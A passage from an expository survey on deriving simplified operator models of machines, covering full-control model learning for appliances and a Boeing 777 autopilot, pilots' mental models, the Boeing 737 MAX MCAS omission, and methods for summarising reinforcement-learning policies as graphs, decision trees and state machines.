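| Video recorder, simple | 20 | 2 | 0.07 s | 0.25 s |
| Video recorder, several tape speeds | 24 | 4 | 0.05 s | 0.43 s |
| Video recorder, timed | 3,352 | 2 | 1.0 s | 0.61 s |
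| Alarm clock, small | 42 | 5 | Failed | 0.51 s |
| Alarm clock, large | 1,734 | 5 | Failed | 31 s |

Partition refinement was faster on the smaller machines that it could handle, and learning was faster on the timed video recorder. Partition refinement failed on both alarm clocks because similarity between their states is not transitive. For the large alarm clock, removing internal actions, which both methods have to do, took about 10 of the 31 seconds.

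Learning helps most when a large machine's behaviour varies little from the operator's point of view. For the timed recorder, the learner's final conjecture had only six states, so the program never had to compare 3,352 states with one another. In the thesis, Combéfis tried a third method that builds the three-valued machine directly from the system model instead of learning it. For the same recorder, that method produced 3,354 states and took 22.6 seconds. But it was the fastest of the three on a model of the Therac-25 radiation machine, taking 0.06 seconds compared with 1.9 for learning.

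The 2013 results weaken the argument that learning is faster. Combéfis tested seven models, some of them the same as before, and partition refinement beat learning on every one. On the timed recorder, partition refinement now took 0.48 seconds and learning 0.99. The largest model was a fuller version of the air conditioner with 194,400 states. Partition refinement reduced it to 1,080 states in 49 seconds, while learning produced no result within the limits of 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. Combéfis had not made partition refinement explore every possible split, which would have slowed it down, and none of the seven machines needed it to. Learning still has the advantage that it can handle machines like the alarm clocks.

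The smallest adequate model may also be far too large for a person. For that description of the air conditioner, the smallest model that meets the full-control requirement has 1,080 states, and nobody will memorise that many to operate a household appliance.

### The two-state video recorder

The largest reduction in the 2011 experiments, from 3,352 states to two, produced one of the least informative models. Its two states amount to "off" and "on". Every command is available whenever the recorder is on, so the operator only needs to know whether it is on to predict which buttons will work.

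The actual recorder can play, stop, fast-forward, rewind, pause and record. It also adjusts its winding speed to the amount of tape left and rewinds by itself at the end. None of this is in the two-state model. In that model, pressing Play or Record leads to the same state, "on", so an operator who knew only this model could not tell that one shows a film and the other may erase it.

The model nevertheless meets the definition of full control exactly. Most of the recorder's 3,352 states differ only in how much tape remains, and without this variable the recorder has 20 states and still gives a two-state model. The ratio of machine size to model size is therefore a poor measure of the model's quality. The version with several tape speeds has a four-state model because some of its buttons are not always available.

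Requiring the model to track the recorder's modes as well would force it to separate recording from playing.

The recorder's description matters as much as the criterion. For the same kind of appliance, the method gave a nearly empty model from one description and a useful warning about the design from another. In the thesis, Combéfis translated the second description from a NASA design tool. It has 1,088 states and a Pause button that does not always work. This version has no adequate model. If the tape has almost run out and the user presses Play, the recorder may be playing, or it may already have reached the end and begun to rewind without any signal. Pause works only while it is playing. Combéfis suggests adding an observation when the recorder switches from playing to rewinding.

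### The Boeing 777 autopilot

The most ambitious test used a model of a Boeing 777 autopilot. Designers at NASA's Ames Research Center had built the model in ADEPT, a prototyping tool in which tables describe how a system reacts to its user and its environment. The model covers only part of the real autopilot's behaviour but still has 38 tables, which deal with the aircraft's heading, altitude and airspeed. In the 2014 paper, Combéfis and colleagues describe translating such tables into state machines automatically.

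The full autopilot model was too large to analyse because it has many variables with wide ranges, and each variable can multiply the number of states by the number of values it can take. Combéfis set aside the tables that only handle the display or interpret button presses, along with a few others, but the remaining 11 tables were still too many.

Some parts, such as the captain's and first officer's flight director switches, were easy to remove because they do not interact with anything else in the model. On their own, the switches form a four-state machine whose smallest adequate model has one state, because both always work. Leaving them in would only have multiplied the number of states.

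Another common way to shrink a model is to group a variable's values, for instance into negative, zero and positive. Combéfis avoided this because it creates ambiguities that the machine does not have. If the model records only that a number is positive, it does not determine whether subtracting one leaves the number positive or makes it zero. The analysis program might then report a danger that does not exist.

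Combéfis instead limited variables to a few values, which can also change the size of the model. The smallest fragment was a single table for selecting an airspeed, with the speed restricted to the five values from 248 to 252 knots. The machine had nine states and the operator's model had five, one for each speed. As with the air conditioner's temperature keys, the model needed all five only because the knob could not turn further at either end of the range. The analyst chose that range, and the original table's range, which is about twice as wide, would have given a model with about twice as many states.

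The fragment with 7,680 states combined four tables for airspeed and heading, again with narrow ranges for the target values. It had nine commands and 66,242 transitions, of which 8,697 were internal actions. The smallest adequate model had 25 states and 180 transitions. All the internal changes in this fragment are therefore harmless in the sense of full control. Because the 25 states describe an autopilot with artificially narrow ranges and leave out altitude, they would need more work before they could be used for training.

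The researchers also analyzed another fragment and found a possible mode confusion in the table that controls airspeed. The program could not build an adequate model when it had to track that table's modes, and it returned a sequence of events that showed why. The researchers traced the problem to the table by hand because their software could not yet relate its results to the original design. They found the problem in a partial prototype model, so the aircraft itself may not have it.

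This result may be more useful than the 25-state model. A design team can act on a single problematic sequence without analysing the whole autopilot. A model for training pilots would have to cover everything they use, and the method could not handle a system of that size.

### Learning from running programs and recorded traces

In all the experiments so far, the teacher answered from a complete system model, so learning only compressed a description the analyst already had. But L\* needs just the answers, which a running program can also supply. To answer a membership query, the software restarts the program, feeds it the sequence of inputs and records the outputs.

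Checking a conjecture is harder without a system model, because nobody can try every possible sequence. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes the usual substitute, random testing. The software runs many input sequences on both the program and the conjecture, and any difference serves as a counterexample. If no difference appears within a set limit, learning stops. The learned model may still be wrong about a sequence the tests never reached, so L\* loses its guarantee of a correct result.

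The algorithms have improved since 2011. Newer versions called TTT and NL\* reduce the number of queries, and others can learn probabilistic machines. Among recent applications, Hajnorouzi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Muškardin and colleagues learned a model of Git, a program that tracks changes to files.

Other methods learn only from recorded traces, such as a program's logs. They commonly arrange the recorded sequences in a tree and merge branches that continue in similar ways. This resembles the merger table, but the evidence is incomplete, so two states may look compatible only because the event that would distinguish them never occurred during recording. This is a serious weakness for operators, since rare events are often the ones that surprise them. Hajnorouzi and colleagues prefer queries for the same reason, since queries can deliberately explore rare or dangerous behaviour.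 However, exploring dangerous behaviour usually requires a simulator, because it would be unsafe to try on a real aircraft.

### Learning a model of the human

Hajnorouzi and colleagues also learned a simplified model of a driver for the car to use, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They wanted to design automation that shares control with a person, which requires predicting what the person will do. They simulated the driver in ACT-R, a software framework that represents human thought as a series of cycles of perceiving, deciding and acting, typically 50 milliseconds each.

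The simulated driver follows another car on a single-lane road and chooses an acceleration from the time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed. The rule for changing the acceleration *a* is

Δ*a* = *k*₁ Δ*h* + *k*₂ (*h* − *h*₀) Δ*t*,

where *h* is the current headway, *h*₀ is the headway the driver wants, Δ*t* is the time step, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The driver thus responds both to changes in the headway and to its distance from the desired value.

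The learner treated four levels of headway as inputs, and the chosen acceleration and the mental steps the simulation took to reach it as outputs. For instance, when a fifth input followed one sequence of four, the simulated driver went through four steps and chose an acceleration of −2. L\* with random testing produced a model with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each of the four inputs in every state.

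The researchers then combined this model with models of the two cars and of sensor errors, and treated the combined model as a game between the automation and everything it does not control. A program searched for a strategy that would keep the following car behind the other one until it reached its destination. This strategy does not intervene when there is no hazard, warns the driver when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high. In a simulated run, when the headway reading had dropped to 0, the driver chose an acceleration of +2, but the automation applied −1 instead.

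The guarantee holds only if the driver behaves as the 13-state model predicts. That model is an approximation even of the simulated driver, since ACT-R can produce behaviour that no finite state machine reproduces exactly. It is also deterministic, so it always responds the same way to the same history of inputs, whereas real drivers vary. The researchers added the model's timing by hand.

With the roles reversed, the automation must be ready for the driver's actions, just as an operator must be ready for a machine's observations. Random testing may have missed some of the driver's actions, and any gap this leaves in the model is a risk for the automation. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running the finished strategy against the full simulated driver and using any failures to improve the learned model. They had not yet applied this procedure in the driving study or tested the model or the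 strategy with real drivers.

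## What do operators actually learn, and what happens when part of the model is left out?

A full-control model describes what an operator ought to know, and it assumes the operator remembers every state and transition, even the rare ones. Real operators forget some of them, and which ones they forget is partly predictable.

### How experience simplifies the rules

In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) tried to explain the gaps that earlier studies had found in what Boeing 737 pilots knew about their autopilot. Javaux first wrote down all 44 rules by which four of the autopilot's modes switch on and off, and estimated that the whole autopilot had more than 100 rules, or even more than 200. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so even a pilot who had memorized it would have had gaps. To work out the rules, Javaux also needed the maintenance manual,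 interviews with instructors and sessions in a simulator.

In Javaux's account, two processes simplify the rules that pilots learn. *Frequential simplification* depends on how often pilots meet a rule and its conditions. They remember a rule weakly if it seldom applies, and they leave out a condition that is almost always met when the rule applies. *Inferential simplification* occurs when a pilot notices that several rules are alike, remembers one general rule in their place, and applies it to a case it does not fit. *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (Javaux, 2002) treats this kind of implicit learning as a basis for predicting operators' errors.

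Both processes affect what pilots believe about a go-around, when they abandon a landing and climb away. The aircraft climbs in go-around mode toward the altitude the pilot has selected, and the autopilot normally switches to capture mode to level off there. For the switch to happen, the selected altitude must also be more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around begins, and the stabiliser trim must be in a position that a single autopilot can handle.

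Go-arounds are rare, so pilots remember this rule weakly. Both conditions are usually met during a go-around, so pilots tend to forget them and remember only that the autopilot captures the selected altitude when the aircraft gets close to it. They have learned the same rule from other climbing modes, where it is correct, so experience with those modes reinforces the mistake. If the selected altitude is too close, the aircraft climbs straight through it. If the trim is the problem, the only cue Javaux mentions is a steady red light at the edge of the pilot's vision, when most pilots are watching the main attitude display.

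The full-control test would not detect this error, because the change to capture mode is an observation, and the test allows extra observations in the pilot's model. In another of Javaux's cases, pilots forget that the altitude-hold switch does not work while the autopilot is following the glide slope to a runway, and they press it repeatedly without effect. The test detects this error if the system model describes the switch as unavailable in that state, because the pilot's model then contains an impossible command, which full control forbids.

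Javaux also tried to measure a rule's difficulty by the average number of conditions a pilot has to check. If a rule has three conditions that must all hold, the pilot always checks the first, checks the second only if the first is true, and checks the third only if the first two are true. When each condition is true half the time, the average is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. But the measure could not explain the gaps in pilots' knowledge, because it ignores how often a rule applies and how much it resembles other rules.

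Javaux called the results preliminary. The frequencies were estimates from instructors, some of whom rarely flew in normal service. The two processes were also chosen to explain difficulties that were already known, although instructors later confirmed some predicted difficulties that nobody had reported. Javaux planned questionnaires and simulator experiments to test the predictions properly.

### Knowing how the system fails

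Experienced operators also know things that no full-control algorithm would compute. Gary Klein, Ron Besuijen and a colleague interviewed eight panel operators, who run petrochemical plants from a control room. The researchers first defined a mental model in the usual way, as a person's understanding of how something works. According to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, what the operators knew led the researchers to widen the definition to four parts: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds, and confusions.

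The study covered only eight people from one industry, so it can show what an operator's knowledge may contain but not how common each part is. Still, a computed model covers the first part of that knowledge and at most some of the second. It includes a failure only if the analyst put it in the system model. A workaround may appear as a sequence of commands, but the model doesn't mark it as the one to use when the normal method fails.

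### Teaching a full-control model in stages

Another practical drawback of a full-control model is that its guarantee applies only to an operator who has learned all of it, so a new employee would have to master the whole system before using it. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis (2017), in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, split the model into small units that an operator can learn one at a time.

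Each unit has to satisfy only symmetric full control, the variant that lets a model omit commands, which they call simply *control*. After every shared sequence of events, the machine's state *s* and the unit's state *h* must satisfy

*A*c(*h*) ⊆ *A*c(*s*) and *A*o(*s*) ⊆ *A*o(*h*).

Every command in the unit must work on the machine, and the unit must include every observation the machine can produce. A program builds the units in three steps:

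1. It computes a smallest full-control model.
2. It cuts the diagram of that model into simple pieces, such as a chain of events, a loop, or two branches that rejoin.
3. It adds to each piece all the observations that can occur in the states the piece reaches, along with any states those observations lead to.

To represent learning, Maudoux and colleagues define a *merge* of two units. The program overlays the two diagrams, starting from the initial state. Whenever the same event leads from a matched pair of states to two further states, the program treats those two as one. Maudoux and colleagues prove that every unit gives control, as does any combination of units, and that all the units together give full control. A trainee can therefore learn the units in any order.

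Their example is a simplified nuclear reactor. The operator can start and stop it and raise or lower its control rods. The reactor may signal that the pressure is too high or too low, and if the operator lets time pass after a high-pressure signal, the reactor can go into an emergency shutdown, called a SCRAM. The smallest full-control model splits into seven units. One unit covers starting and stopping. If another covers starting the reactor and then raising the rods any number of times, an operator who has learned both can start the reactor, raise the rods, stop it, start it again and raise them again, a sequence that is in neither unit alone.

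The start-and-stop unit also includes the pressure warnings, because the machine can produce them at any time once it is running. A trainee who knows only this unit will not be surprised by a warning but will not know what to do about it. Maudoux and colleagues suggest that the trainee read the manual or ask a more experienced user. The unit is safe only in that it prevents surprises, so a trainee at a real reactor would need supervision.

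The unit leaves out the SCRAM only because the system model treats the delay before it as a command, as though the operator decided when time passes. Maudoux and colleagues acknowledge that if the delay were an observation, no operator could prevent the SCRAM, and that handling time properly requires more advanced techniques.

They did not test the units on trainees. They support the merge with examples and intuition and leave a comparison with existing training material for later work. They also assume that people remember everything they learn and combine it without error. If Javaux is right, a trainee might forget a unit about a rare warning or confuse it with a more familiar one.

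### Why Boeing left MCAS out of the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer omits part of the system from the operator's model. The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing added MCAS to counter this by trimming the nose down. As first delivered, MCAS worked in manual flight with the flaps retracted and relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Pilots could stop or reverse it with their trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later.

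Cost was one reason for the omission. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found a Boeing email warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. In 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew's operations manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing also tried to persuade regulators not to require more expensive simulator training for MAX pilots, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

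Boeing's safety assessment also made knowledge of MCAS seem unnecessary, because a pilot could in principle carry out every step of the expected response without having heard of it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumptions behind the assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing expected pilots to notice unwanted trim from the moving trim wheel, the flight path or the heavier control column, and to counter it with the normal controls. If the trim kept running, it expected them to recognise a *runaway stabiliser* and follow a procedure they already knew, which includes switching off the trim motor with two cutout switches and trimming by hand. Boeing tested the pilots' response regardless of what had caused the trim to move.

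*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had expected crews to respond correctly to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, even though the crews did not know the system existed. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation and judged that the condition could be catastrophic, according to Fortune's report on the House investigation (2020).

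### What the pilots faced

The NTSB compared three flights on which a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. The first two were on the same Lion Air aircraft, on consecutive days.

| Flight | Written guidance by then | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the day before the accident | No description of MCAS | Countered several trim inputs, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed |
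| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | No description of MCAS | Countered more than 20 inputs, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure | Used the cutout switches, but then apparently switched the motor back on | 157 people died |

On all three flights, the left sensor read much higher than the right one, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 on the Ethiopian one. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and other alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The unwanted trim began only after the crews had retracted the flaps, when they were already dealing with what looked like a problem with their airspeed or altitude readings.

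Boeing had not tested this combination. In its simulator trials, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots faced no shaking column or disagreeing instruments. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alerts would affect pilots' responses. None of the three crews started the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first unwanted input. The trim also came in bursts of nine or ten seconds with pauses in between, rather than as the continuous movement Boeing expected pilots to recognise.

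The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots will respond, and require aircraft to have tools that show crews which action to take first. Both recommendations concern what pilots do under pressure, which even an accurate manual cannot show.

### How much did the missing description matter?

The Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond properly (report quoted in AIN, 2019). But *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigators listed this as one of nine contributing factors. The others included a miscalibrated sensor that maintenance staff had failed to detect and a missing alert that would have told the crew the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

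MCAS pushed the nose down on these flights because a sensor failed and the system did not compare both sensors before acting. Describing MCAS in the manual would not have prevented that. The missing description affected what happened next, when the crew had to work out why the aircraft kept trimming itself.

The three flights also show that a description was neither strictly necessary nor enough. The crew on the day before the accident landed safely without one, but they responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed. They dealt with several activations first, and when the captain once switched the trim motor back on, the problem returned. According to The Independent, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit also helped them.

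After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure that described the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack reading and told crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling hard on the column. The flight recorder shows electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the motor was on again. MCAS activated five seconds after those inputs. Three flights can't show how much a full description of MCAS would have improved the crews' chances, particularly because the flights also differed in the size of the sensor error and the people on board.

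### Do operators need more than their procedures?

Leaving out MCAS would be reasonable if operators needed to know only what their procedures use. Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested a version of this idea in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, in experiments also reported in a 1984 journal article. They noted that some word processor makers already wrote instructions on this principle, and that people use telephones successfully without knowing how the network works.

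Their device was a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights, and the task was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned them by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a short text that presented the panel as the weapon control of the starship in *Star Trek*. In this account, power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the operator selected which accumulator supplied the weapon.

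The people who had studied the diagram learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the last a week later, they used a correct procedure 80 percent of the time, compared with the rote group's 67 percent. Some of the taught procedures contained unnecessary steps, and after a week the diagram group skipped these steps in 48 percent of the cases where this was possible, while the rote group did so in 16 percent.

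These results count against teaching procedures alone, because the rote group had been taught a procedure for every situation in the tests and still did worse. Learning the diagram improved accuracy and flexibility but lengthened total training, because it took 1,141 seconds and saved only about 760 seconds of procedure training. The rote group took 64 percent longer to learn the first normal procedure, but a week later nearly everyone in both groups still performed it correctly.

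The diagram also led some participants to conclude wrongly that the device could not work, so they did not press the firing button. This mistake accounted for 28 percent of the diagram group's errors and only 5 percent of the rote group's. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a model of the device can impair some aspects of performance.

In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. In their first round of malfunctions, the five with the diagram averaged 9.2 actions per situation and the five without it averaged 23.1. Those without it called the device random and suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. By the last round, trial and error had made their procedures about as efficient as the other group's, but an airline crew cannot repeat a malfunction until they find what works.

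*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) describes a further experiment that tested which part of the explanation helped. Some people were told how the controls connected to the internal parts, with or without the science-fiction story. Others got only the story and its invented physics, or no explanation. People who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions on average to find a procedure, and the others needed 21.0. Neither the story nor the physics made a significant difference.

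Kieras and Bovair therefore thought an explanation of a device could be superficial and incomplete, as long as it let people infer what to do. By that standard, a useful page for pilots could have left out the aerodynamics behind MCAS and stated that the system relies on one angle-of-attack sensor, that pulling the column does not stop it, that it resumes five seconds after pilots trim against it, and that the cutout switches disconnect it. The experiments give a reason to expect such a page to help, but their participants were working out how to make a light flash, with no shaking column, conflicting alarms or danger if they got it wrong.

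## How is a simplified model learned from a trained AI agent?

The algorithms for autopilots start from a system model with a list of states, but an agent trained by *reinforcement learning* has no such list. During training, a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers that are tuned together, none of which has a label like "capture mode".

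Learning a simplified model is also harder because the agent's inputs are often continuous, such as a speed or an angle, so a program cannot work through every pair of states as it does with the merger table. The environment may also be random, so the same action in the same state can have several results. An operator then wants to know which results are likely, not only which are possible.

The full-control test is not much help either. If a person only watches the agent, there are no commands, so a one-state model in which any action can happen at any time passes the test. Methods for trained agents therefore try instead to predict which action the agent will take and, in some cases, what will happen next.

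Several methods use two functions that training often produces along with the agent's policy. *V*(*s*) is the average total reward the agent receives from state *s* onward if it follows its policy. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average total if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. In both totals, later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones.

### Graphs over grouped states

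Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes a robot's policy and answers questions about it. The system uses *predicates*, yes-or-no tests of the robot's state that each have a phrase attached, such as "the cart is moving right". It matches a question to a template, finds the states the question concerns, works out which predicates hold in them, and combines their phrases into an answer. It works with both hand-written and trained controllers. However, someone has to choose the predicates in advance, and its answers cannot include anything the predicates don't cover.

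Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the groups of states automatically. They call the result an *abstract policy graph*. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow has a probability. Their program needs the policy, its value function *V* and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It also needs states made up of yes-or-no features. It builds the groups as follows:

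1. It sorts the transitions by action and discards any in which the current policy would have acted differently.
2. Within each group, it calculates how much each feature matters to the value. The importance of a feature is (*q*₀ − *q*₁)√(*p*₀*p*₁), where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of states in which the feature is absent and present, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the average values of those states.
3. It finds the feature with the largest importance in any group, ignoring the sign, and splits that group in two by that feature.
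4. It repeats the last two steps until no importance exceeds a set threshold.

The probability on the arrow from group *i* to group *n* is then a simple proportion:

*P*(*i*, *n*) = (transitions from group *i* that end in group *n*) / (all transitions from group *i*).

The program forecasts several steps ahead by multiplying probabilities along the arrows. This assumes that the next group depends only on the current group, not on how the agent got there or which of the group's states it is in.

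Grouping states by value and action can produce wrong forecasts. Suppose a warehouse robot takes a red or a blue parcel from a shelf and drives forward through a corridor. At the junction, it turns left with a red parcel and right with a blue one. Both destinations are equally far away, so being in the corridor has the same value for either colour. The action is also the same, so the program puts these states into one group. If 90 of 100 recorded parcels were red, the arrow from the corridor to "turn left" has a probability of 0.9. A robot that has just taken a blue parcel always enters the corridor, so the graph forecasts a left turn with a probability of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, although the robot never turns left with a blue parcel. Each arrow is correct as an average over the recordings, but the forecast is wrong because the corridor group does not distinguish between red and blue parcels.

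The two corridor states should not share a group under Topin and Veloso's own definition, because the agent's later actions differ. Their program compares values instead, because comparing all later actions would often take too much computation. Heymann and Degani's merger table would have separated the two states if each action had been a specification class, because driving forward from them leads to states in different classes.

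Topin and Veloso tested the method on an artificial production task in which an agent makes an item from parts that it has to make first. When the outcomes of actions were certain, the forecasts of later actions were consistently correct. When parts sometimes survived being used and sometimes did not, accuracy fell steadily, but not sharply, with the number of steps. The graphs stayed small even when the task had more than a billion states, because the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. But the task already consisted of yes-or-no features, and the policies came from an exact calculation, not a neural network, so the results do not show how well the method works on a network's irregularities.

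McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, combined a graph of this kind with descriptions in words. Their program records at most 500 steps of behaviour and trains a tree to separate the recorded states from artificial ones scattered evenly over the possible values. The branches of this tree enclose the regions where real states are dense, and these regions become the groups. Cutting the tree off at a lower height gives fewer and broader groups. The program chooses the height that minimises

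*value error* + *action uncertainty* + α × *number of groups*.

The value error is the average squared difference between a group's value and the value its outgoing arrows predict. Action uncertainty measures how much the agent's actions vary within a group. The constant α sets the penalty for each extra group, so the designer still decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller graph.

CAPS labels the groups only after it has formed them. A user supplies predicates, and the program includes one in a group's label if it holds in more than a set share of the group's states. Under Hayes and Shah's rule, a predicate must hold in all of them, so one exceptional state can remove it. McCalmon and colleagues compared the two rules on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. For one group, the strict rule gave no description. CAPS described the pole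 as upright and the cart as on the left or in the middle, moving left or right, which rules out very little. The looser rule can also produce labels that are false for some states in the group.

The graphs can still reveal behaviour that people would not guess. In the Mountain Car task, a weak car must climb out of a valley, and most people would expect it to accelerate toward the goal on the right. The CAPS graph shows that the agent varies its actions at the bottom to build momentum, climbs high on the left slope, and then stops accelerating as it rolls back toward the goal. When online workers saw a frame from this task, 70 percent of those with the CAPS graph identified both the matching group and the agent's next action, compared with 16 percent of those with the next best graph. The competing graphs had no verbal labels, so much of the difference may come from the labels rather than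 the grouping. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) later extended CAPS with counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

### Decision trees that imitate the policy

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the agent's inputs, such as whether the pole leans left. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. A simple model trained to imitate a complex one is called a *surrogate*, and trees are the most common surrogates for policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and listed 34 works that build a surrogate of a policy, including 17 with trees and nine with graphs. The search covered papers up to 2024, but the newest tree work dates from 2022.

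*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced the best-known method, VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's neural network. Like DAgger, the older method it is based on, VIPER lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. It repeats this for many rounds and keeps the best tree. Letting the tree act is important because a tree that makes a mistake can reach states the network never visited, and recordings of the network alone would include no examples of what to do there.

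VIPER also weights the states by how much a wrong action can cost. The weight of a state is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where the minimum is over all available actions. This is the reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action in *s* and following its policy from then on. Suppose that *V* is 10 in two states, but the worst action is worth 9.9 in one and 0 in the other. The weights are 0.1 and 10, so VIPER draws the second state for training 100 times as often. In cart-pole, a wrong move matters little while the pole is steady but can end the run when the pole is about to fall, and a small tree has to get the second kind of state right.

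Counting all errors equally can favour the worse tree. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task with two candidate policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. As the task gets longer, the left policy disagrees with the network on a shrinking share of steps, while the right policy still disagrees on a substantial share. The left policy is therefore more accurate, but it earns nothing, while the right policy earns almost the full reward. Measuring the reward lost through each disagreement ranks the two correctly.

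VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores on cart-pole, on a toy version of the video game Pong, and on Atari Pong when the input was positions and speeds instead of pixels. They were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify. When they verified the tree for the toy game, they found a case in which it would miss the ball, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. However, no operator will remember a tree with hundreds of nodes.

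*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between a tree's size and its performance. A more basic problem is that some networks cannot be approximated well by any small tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the network badly also performs badly. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

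VIPER's weighting makes sense for a tree that will replace the network, but less so for a tree meant to help an operator predict what the agent will do. Suppose that in some state the agent can only pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both are equally good. That state has zero weight, so the tree can choose the wrong side every time without losing any reward, even though a person standing beside the obstacle would want to know which side the agent will take. Unlike a policy graph, a tree also predicts only one decision at a time, not where an action leads or what the agent will do afterwards.

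### State machines from recurrent networks

Some agents have a memory, so their next action depends on more than the current input. A *recurrent* network stores this memory as a list of numbers, which it updates with each new input. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert such a network into a *Moore machine*, a state machine in which each state specifies an action, and the current state and input together determine the next state.

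Other researchers had already used membership and equivalence queries, the same kinds of question as in L\*, to extract state machines from recurrent networks that recognise languages. Koul and colleagues note that those methods do not apply directly to policies, which have to output actions. They also wanted a machine that was part of the network and not a separate imitation of it. Their method has five steps:

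1. Run the agent and record the contents of its memory and the features it computes from its inputs.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features, to compress each recorded list of numbers into a short code and then reconstruct it. Each position in the code can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a code with eight positions has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible values.
3. Insert these small networks into the original one, so that everything the agent remembers or takes in passes through a code. If performance drops, retrain the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
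4. Run the combined network and list the codes that occur and the transitions between them. Each memory code becomes a state.
5. Merge equivalent states with Paull and Unger's method, from which the merger table also comes, and merge inputs that always have the same effect.

On artificial tasks where the correct machine was known in advance, the converted networks scored perfectly in every setting but one, where accuracy was 98 percent. In Atari Pong, a machine with three memory states and ten kinds of input played perfectly.

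The machines also revealed habits that are hard to see by watching the agents play. In some Atari games, the agent made no meaningful use of its memory and reacted only to the current input. In others, it made no meaningful use of its inputs and played a more or less fixed sequence of moves. An operator would want to know this, because an agent that ignores its inputs will not respond when something changes.

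Even a three-state machine may be hard to understand. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) says that such machines give insight into a policy, for instance by revealing cycles, but that their states and inputs are hard to interpret. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) adds that the merging step can combine states with different meanings. In Pong, for example, a player might distinguish between waiting for the opponent to return the ball and waiting for a new ball. If the agent acts the same way in both situations and afterwards, the algorithm merges them.

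Merged states in the gearbox model still had names that the driver knew, such as "medium", but a merged state in an extracted machine has only a code. The inputs to the Pong machine are also codes. A driver can hear a gear shift, but one Pong input may cover many different screens, and a person who cannot tell which code the current screen belongs to cannot follow the machine. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) addresses the merging problem with a different reduction, which preserves the policy's key decision points.

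The machine also contains only the transitions that the program recorded. As with models learned from logs, a rare event may be missing, and the machine then doesn't show what the agent would do if it occurred.

### Explanations in words from a distilled tree

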